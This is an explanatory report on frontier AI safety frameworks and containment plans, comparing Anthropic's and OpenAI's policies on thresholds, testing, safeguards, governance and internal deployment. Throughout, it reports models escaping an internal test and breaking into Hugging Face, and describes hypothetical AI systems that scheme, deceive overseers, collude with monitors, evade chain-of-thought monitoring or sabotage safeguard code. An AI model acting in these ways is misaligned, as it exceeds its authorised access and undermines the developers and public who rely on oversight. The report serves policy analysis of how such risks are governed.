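# Containment plans and safety frameworks for autonomous AI systems: what they contain and how they are evaluated

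## What are safety frameworks and containment plans?

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out how an AI developer will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, known as frontier models. These risks include mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human oversight. Examples of such frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

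A containment plan is much narrower than a safety framework. It is a procedure for when a developer catches one of its models evading control, and it specifies in advance which permissions to revoke, who may still use the model and when staff should shut it down. The best-known developers have all published a safety framework. However, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practice in frontier AI development, graded five developers in August 2026 and found that most had neither published nor demonstrated a containment plan, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

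### Why autonomy changes the problem

A chatbot that only answers questions does serious harm mostly when a person acts on its answers. A developer can therefore put most of its safeguards at the point where the public gets access to the model. Safeguards are measures, such as a filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen, that lower the chance or the harm of misuse or of unauthorised action by the model itself. If the developer never releases the model, most of the danger from people acting on its answers never arises.

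Agents disrupt this arrangement. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, a browser or a set of passwords, that can work on a task for hours without a person approving each step. Its actions affect real computers as soon as it takes them. These effects start when someone at the company first switches the agent on, which may be months before a release, and they continue even if the company never releases it.

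Testing adds risk that is hard to avoid, because measuring how well a model can hack requires giving it hacking tasks and reducing its tendency to refuse them. In July 2026, OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for an internal test when the models, one of them unreleased, escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the company statement in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The break-in came more than 30 hours after the escape, based on figures in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

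Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before release, such as when an engineer lets an unreleased model edit the company's code. At this stage, OpenAI's employees can give a model far broader access than any customer has. They can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and the company acknowledges that this raises the risk, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported in November 2026.

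The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warned that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if the system leaked or was stolen, or if something went wrong during internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes in more detail how things could go wrong. In one of its pathways to loss of control, a company automates its AI research with a system that it doesn't know is "scheming", meaning that the system conceals its aims from its developers. The company might even replace its safety researchers with such a system, which would then be helping to build and check its successors.

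How well developers protect themselves at this stage is in dispute. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written with leading OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. These claims could both be true, because monitoring is only one safeguard and OpenAI is only one company. OpenAI's statement is also self-reported.

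The question has also become more pressing because withholding a model from release no longer does much to limit risk. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, citing Axios, reported in November 2026 that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have been debating whether to keep the strongest unreleased models for internal use only. That would be the cautious choice for a chatbot, but with an agent it means the company's most capable system keeps the most privileged access, out of public view.

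### Framework, containment and plan

Safety frameworks and containment plans are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new agent can break into computer networks.

In a safety framework, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must strengthen its protections. For example, this might be "can break into a well-defended company network without human help". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines these frameworks as processes for deciding when a system has reached a high-risk threshold and for triggering risk assessments and protective measures once it has.

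Containment limits what a model can reach or do during a test, and those limits should hold even if the model works against them. OpenAI's November post gives the example of combining sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) that restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Containment is a kind of safeguard. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classifies sandboxing as access control, along with user verification and staged release. Unlike safeguards within the model, such as training it to refuse requests, containment operates outside it, so a developer who doubts the model, and therefore its refusals, can still rely on a measure such as removing the network cable.

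The containment plan covers what people do after the agent has bypassed these controls or tried to. Guidelight defines it as a protocol that a developer prepares in advance and activates on detecting that a model is attempting to bypass control. It has to specify which access rights the developer revokes, who can keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when the system must go fully offline. For the imaginary agent, the developer would revoke its passwords immediately, allow only a named incident team to run it, and shut down every copy if another one also tried to bypass control.

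Even good containment probably doesn't make the plan unnecessary, since OpenAI concluded in July that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues in Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) that a developer has to set the permissions, the operating limits and the point of shutdown before an emergency. During an incident, the people deciding may depend on the model for their daily work, may have a release date to meet, and will probably not yet understand what happened, which makes it a bad time to decide the rule for shutting the model down.

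### Loss of control, and some other terms

"Loss of control" means that an AI system is operating outside anyone's effective oversight, such as an agent that keeps running on outside servers after its developer believes it has stopped. It comes in degrees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of that summer's incidents at Level 2 of a graded scale because models broke through their boundaries and acted on real systems without specific authorisation.

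Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects talk of "rogue" models and lost control. In comments quoted by Common Dreams, she argues that it confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system that was doing the task people had set it. She adds that few people understand the limits of sandboxing or the tools that developers give these systems.

The disagreement matters less for containment than it seems to, because flawed containment fails in the same way whether the model is pursuing a high test score or a goal it has concealed. It matters more for the plan. If the task was badly specified, the developer can fix it and restart the model. If the model was hiding something, restarting it is much riskier, even with better containment, so a plan should say who decides which of these happened.

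The remaining terms are simpler. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation trigger | Any test result, behaviour or event that obliges a developer to move to a stricter response | A model in training reaches the live internet, so the developer has to stop the run. |
| Circuit breaker | A rule or mechanism that halts a model's activity after a set amount of flagged behaviour | An agent that makes three forbidden attempts to open a network connection loses its session. |
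| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a given activity is safe enough to go ahead | Before a training run, a team argues in writing that the sandbox withstood its own best attacks and that monitors would catch an escape. |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside reviewer with continuing access close to that of an employee | A reviewer from an independent institute reads the developer's incident logs every week, on the same system as the staff. |
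| Verifiable commitment | A promise whose wording lets an outsider with stated evidence tell whether the developer kept it | "We will publish our test results within 30 days of release" qualifies, and "we will take appropriate precautions" does not. |

Escalation triggers can be based on a model's capabilities or its behaviour. A containment plan needs behavioural triggers because a model may get around a limit while scoring well below every capability threshold in the framework.

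### If the model can do X

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise: if the model can do X, then we do Y before Z.

OpenAI's safety framework, for example, sets a threshold called High for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then delay deployment until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reproduces the wording.

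OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, for capabilities that open an unprecedented route to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards for these capabilities must be in place during development, whatever the plans for release. For a system that can act by itself, this timing is arguably the most important part of the commitment, because a promise that takes effect only at release does not cover a test that goes wrong two months earlier.

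An if-then commitment doesn't require anyone to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive, so a company that thinks it is decades away can make the same commitment as one that expects it next year. It also gives engineers a goal. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the result as a kind of roadmap of the protections a firm needs by the time each capability arrives.

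A developer can leave any part of a safety framework vague. The UK government recommended defining each threshold by observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. It acknowledged that the science of testing was not mature enough to provide such observations for every risk, and suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds so that a company would act before a model passed the main one.

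A safety framework may commit a developer to protections that it has not yet defined. Anthropic's 2025 policy tied each threshold to a tier of protection called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. A model able to help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction required ASL-3. A model able to boost a state's weapons programme required ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined, as *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a survey on the forum LessWrong, points out. Developers also promise to keep risk at an "acceptable level", but METR (2025) noted in an earlier edition of its comparison that there was no consensus on what that level is.

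### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September. In October, shortly before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the British government encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies. Under the approach it described, which it called "responsible capability scaling", companies assess the risks, set thresholds in advance, tie particular protections to each threshold, and are prepared to pause if those protections aren't in place. The government said none of this was mandatory. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December.

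At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR had three policies to compare that August. By December 2025 it counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents that METR didn't count. The policies vary considerably, and only nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds.

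Some of the conditions in these frameworks have since been met. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or that it is safe despite having one because of its safeguards. For a while, companies relied on the first argument. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, so the case for safety now depends on the safeguards working. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, Anthropic was treating its top model, Opus 4.1, as requiring ASL-3 protections by September 2025.

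All of that concerned people misusing models. OpenAI, at least, gave less attention to models acting without authorisation. Its April 2025 framework listed biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as categories with mature tests and standing safeguards. It put long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards on a research list while the company worked out what the threats were and how to test for them. Sixteen months later, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document, much of which still dated from 2023. The rewrite followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

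## What does a developer's safety framework contain?

Most safety frameworks have the same main components. METR groups the contents of the policies it compared under headings such as capability thresholds, the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), deployment safeguards, conditions for halting, testing, accountability and updates. A developer chooses which risks to watch, sets thresholds, tests its models against them, adds safeguards, decides whether to proceed, reports on the decision and later revises the framework, roughly in that order.

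Each part depends on the ones before it. A strict safeguard for a dangerous capability does nothing if the developer never tests for that capability, and careful testing does little if the chief executive can set aside the results.

### Which versions are in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. This was the fourth revision since Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI has also had a Frontier Governance Framework since May 2026, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

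OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August but doesn't appear to have published it. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, links to Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, so that version is probably still in force.

That is awkward for OpenAI because in version 2 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but doesn't define that standard. OpenAI instead set out the safeguards for Astra in the September announcement. A blog post is much faster to write than a framework revision, but it doesn't have to go through the framework's procedure for changes.

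Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were also among METR's twelve, and their 2025 frameworks show how much the same parts can vary. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 extended safety-case reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta promised to stop developing any model whose critical risk it could not reduce. xAI set numerical limits, such as a dishonesty rate below 50% on one benchmark. The companies may have replaced these frameworks since.

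### How Anthropic reorganised its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was mostly a set of rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required AI Safety Level in place in time.

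Version 3 dropped that arrangement. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, though some commitments in an appendix take effect if competitors' behaviour meets certain conditions.

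The argument has some force, but every frontier developer could make the same argument about the others. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

The two lists, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry, now appear side by side in a table with a row for each capability threshold, and they can differ greatly. If a model could help a well-funded team develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or misuse the model, which would probably require security at about level 4 on the five-level scale of the research institute RAND.

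Most of the detail has moved into two further kinds of document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. One goal is to have central records of all the company's critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic says these are public goals against which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments", and it has already revised some of them. The public version is redacted, but all full-time employees can read the full text.

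Some goals have clear completion criteria. Anthropic promised to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company judged that it had met this self-imposed goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

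Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In each one, it has to describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, what those models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, looks a lot like a safety case. It addresses the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims Anthropic did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report then lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

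Anthropic has in effect replaced a checklist with an argument, because it found that listing the controls for future models in advance was too rigid. That is plausible, since both attacks and defences change within months. However, an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a completed checklist, because judging it takes expertise and access to the evidence. Anthropic itself warns that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment.

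### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the law. The document serves as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to have, and as the public summary of the company's safety framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote as its own policy, "remains the foundation" of its approach.

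The two frameworks differ mainly in how severe an outcome must be to count. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the governance framework's threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

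The governance framework also includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risk categories, presumably because European rules call for it. OpenAI had removed this risk, under the name persuasion, from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm. OpenAI has not set levels for harmful manipulation and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

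Otherwise the two documents overlap heavily. The governance framework sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control capabilities into three tiers, and its top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. Keeping the documents separate lets OpenAI change its own policy without revising a legal text, but an outsider has to read both to know what the company has promised. Companies and lawmakers also influence each other. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind were a foundation for the Californian and European rules.

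### Risks and thresholds

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track most closely. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must be on the scale described above and new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools available in 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to repair.

The measurement criterion keeps out risks that nobody can test well yet, which is why several of the risks from autonomous models are only on OpenAI's research list. Being on that list still has some consequences. For example, if a model reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against misalignment.

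Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. The third concerns misaligned AI systems that have access to sensitive assets, and the fourth concerns systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI. None covers cyberattacks, the category in which Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level.

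As a result, the two companies would probably classify the same event differently. If an agent hacked its way out of a test, OpenAI would treat it mainly as a matter of cyber capability, and Anthropic mainly as a matter of misalignment. The classification affects what happens next, because a cyber threshold depends on what the agent can do, while Anthropic's misalignment threshold also depends on how much the company relies on the agent and what it lets the agent access.

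### Testing

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, each with a score, fixed in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. If the result is unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside evaluation. Testers use the strongest available settings and tools, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a way to make it perform better.

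OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, considering the test scores along with other factors, such as how reliable the tests were. OpenAI reports that, as a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

Anthropic has gradually moved away from fixed tests. Its first policy specified evaluations and required them every three months. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. It also replaced the specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In the current version, Anthropic says it can't specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will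 show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Such flexibility is hard to avoid, because tests quickly become too easy for new models. It also means that judgement matters most for the most capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

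### Safeguards and security

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI has to consider both that a malicious user could exploit it and that a misaligned model could cause the harm itself. To address misuse, the company can argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch malicious users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address misalignment, it can argue that the model can't act autonomously, that it has good values or follows instructions, that oversight would catch it, or that the system gives it no way to do damage.

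These arguments go into a Safeguards Report, in which staff match each plausible route to severe harm with particular safeguards and state how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. For an agent that can hack, OpenAI might rely on the system's design and oversight, denying the agent internet access and requiring human approval for certain actions. One way to test the security controls is to see whether the model can defeat deliberately weakened versions of them. If it can't, the real controls probably have some safety margin.

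OpenAI describes all these safeguards as illustrative and has no checklist it must complete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance. The objection seems right, since a safeguard that stops 90 per cent of attacks and one that stops 99.99 per cent could both "sufficiently minimize" a risk, depending on who is judging.

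Frameworks need to address theft separately, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove the safeguards. For High models, OpenAI requires layered defences, strict access limits, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular outside audits.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing a model, from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It argued that the threats that motivated the standard didn't depend much on such people. In its current recommendations for the industry, however, Anthropic says developers whose systems can automate AI research should guard even against employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

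### The decision to proceed

Suppose OpenAI has built an agent that can break into well-defended networks, and wants to sell access to it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision would go through these steps:

1. Staff run the automated tests and submit a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group decides whether the agent has reached the High cyber threshold or needs further testing. In this case it has reached High.
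3. Staff submit a Safeguards Report. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.
4. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

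OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block decisions, and leadership can make them without the group. OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms, which it can renew, and also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and the framework doesn't require the board to see a decision before it takes effect.

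It is also unclear how many people are doing the underlying work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the Safety Advisory Group may be relying on reports from people with other priorities.

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy. They approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic gives no rule for resolving disagreements between the two officials and no procedure for the board to reverse an ordinary decision, although a board can normally instruct or replace a chief executive.

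Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. This safeguard is sensible because the argument is tempting and could justify almost anything if enough competitors were reckless.

OpenAI's framework says it may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than that developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The framework does not require the board's approval for this.

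### Reporting and revision

For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying the model, redacting what it thinks necessary. It promises independent testing only if it decides a deployment warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Under the governance framework, OpenAI writes a Model Report for each covered model and considers at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models.

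Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the full text, but the company now considers some of the information too sensitive. It requires a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the redactions would prevent an outside researcher from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

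Employees provide another check. Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. OpenAI's employees can also raise concerns and request a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

Developers can change all these rules. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes each new version with a changelog by the day it takes effect. The company revised its automated research threshold in April and July 2026, explaining that the concept had "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI reviews the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and its leadership decides on changes after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. OpenAI must publish material changes to the governance framework, with reasons,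 within 30 days.

A company can therefore rewrite a threshold as one of its models approaches it. This may be reasonable, since a developer understands a capability better once its models are close to having it. But readers need to compare the versions to tell whether the change clarified the threshold or weakened it, so a detailed changelog is useful.

| Part | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) |
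|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons including nuclear, manipulation, loss of control |
| Thresholds | Four | High and Critical in each category | Three tiers for most risks, none for manipulation |
| Testing | No fixed tests; evidence and reasoning in Risk Reports | Automated tests, then deep dives where needed | Automated tests plus other evidence |
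| Safeguards | Company plan, with separate recommendations for the industry | Illustrative safeguards, set out for each model in a Safeguards Report | Mitigations that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person, whom the board can overrule | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |
| Reporting | Risk Report every three to six months | Results for major deployments | Model Reports |
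| Revision | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Leadership decides, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Legal department oversees, with board committees informed of material changes |
| Internal use | Models that pose significantly greater risk than those already covered | Some agents, with safeguards that depend on the category | "In some cases" |

### What the frameworks leave out

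All three documents are least detailed on internal deployment. The Preparedness Framework covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use if they substantially advance the frontier, but its requirements depend on the category. If a model reaches High for biological weapons, the framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. If it reaches High for cyberattacks, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework doesn't define.

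In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High threshold for AI self-improvement requires only security controls. This is strange, because a model that speeds up AI research does most of its work inside the company that built it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says this version is much better than the first because it covers misalignment during internal deployment, but notes that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against it.

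The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested internally, not deployed. At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, but it requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour only for large-scale internal use. The framework does let OpenAI apply its rules to a model partway through development if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk. This depends on good forecasts, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do.

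The governance framework adds little here because it covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that the company has determined poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes this determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. By then, the model may have been in use inside the company for weeks. The next Risk Report must also review how Anthropic decided to deploy the model.

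Both companies appear to do more than their frameworks require. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment. OpenAI said in November that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. But it also said that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not settle who must approve an agent's first internal use.

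The frameworks contain even less about stopping an agent that is already running. OpenAI has an incident response plan for AI safety, but the governance framework only outlines it and doesn't specify which permissions staff would revoke or when they would shut a model down.

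## Which capabilities oblige a developer to add safeguards?

A capability threshold obliges a developer to add safeguards because of what a model could do, even if the model has behaved well so far. For autonomous systems, the capabilities that matter most are breaking into computers, doing AI research and evading oversight. A model that can break into computers may be able to leave its sandbox. One that can do AI research could help build more capable successors, and one that can evade oversight could do either without anyone noticing.

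Anthropic's thresholds cover automated research and misaligned models with access to sensitive assets, but not cyberattacks. OpenAI has thresholds for all three across its two frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its highest threshold for cyberattacks, so readers can compare that threshold's wording with what the company did.

### How OpenAI words its thresholds

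In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat.

For cyberattacks, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, with no person helping, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity against many well-defended critical systems. Zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

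The cyber threshold is partly about containment, because OpenAI had its own security in mind as well as the threat from criminals and hostile states. It warns that a model that can act alone for long periods and bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce "all other risks". For example, such a model might be able to tamper with the computers that run the tests for biological weapons capabilities.

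For AI self-improvement, OpenAI rates a model High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator of this is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that, for several months, models advance by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, such as an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 in four weeks.

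The lagging indicator would trigger the duty to halt development very late. OpenAI might need three months to confirm the trend, and at one generation every four weeks, it would have built about three new generations of model by then. The leading indicator avoids this delay, but judging when an agent has become a superhuman scientist is much harder than measuring how long a project took.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines three tiers for loss of control, which include thresholds for evading oversight. A Tier 2 model performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as an expert and can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". This includes evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a task. At Tier 3, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect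 or rule out evasion of human control". OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

These tiers seem hard to test for. A model that can reliably evade detection could presumably also evade some of the tests for that ability. Tier 3 depends as much on the quality of the monitors as on the model, so a company could cross it by letting its monitoring deteriorate. This definition is reasonable because the danger does depend on both, but it means the threshold shifts whenever the monitoring changes.

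OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lists "undermining safeguards" as a research category. It covers a model's ability and tendency to do things like deceive its overseers, collude with monitoring models or plant weaknesses in the code of its own safeguards. The category has no High or Critical level. If OpenAI finds this behavior or ability in a model that is already High or Critical in another category, the company must show that its safeguards would still work. The requirement does not apply to a model that is good at sabotage but below every other threshold.

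### From a test score to a decision

A developer can't directly test whether a model could break into many critical systems, because the test would be a crime. The warning scores that OpenAI sets in advance are therefore based on proxy tasks that resemble the dangerous one.

Suppose a company builds ten practice networks and decides that a model breaking into six of them would be a warning sign. A model that breaks into one is probably well below the threshold for adding safeguards, since real networks with alert defenders are harder to break into. A model that breaks into nine might be above that threshold, or might only be good at practice networks. OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has.

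If a model stays below every warning score, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may choose not to investigate further. Expert judgement matters most when a model scores well, because experts then have to consider whether the practice tasks were realistic, whether the model had seen similar ones in training, and how much help it would need in the real world.

A developer can add a safety margin to avoid discovering a dangerous capability too late. Under its first policy, Anthropic designed tests to trigger at slightly lower levels of ability than those it was worried about. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. OpenAI also applies "appropriate safety margins" under its governance framework, but doesn't specify their size there.

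When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it usually means that the model now scores too high on the tests that used to show it was below the threshold. The developer may have no direct evidence that the model has the dangerous capability. OpenAI sometimes treats such models as having crossed the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is harmless.

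A false alarm at the High level has fairly minor consequences, because the company only adds some unnecessary safeguards. At the Critical level, the company could lose months of work on its best model. It therefore has a strong incentive to look for firmer evidence before it applies the rule, and waiting is also riskiest at this level.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyberattack capability, according to a statement quoted by IT Brief New Zealand. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests of Astra and some expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

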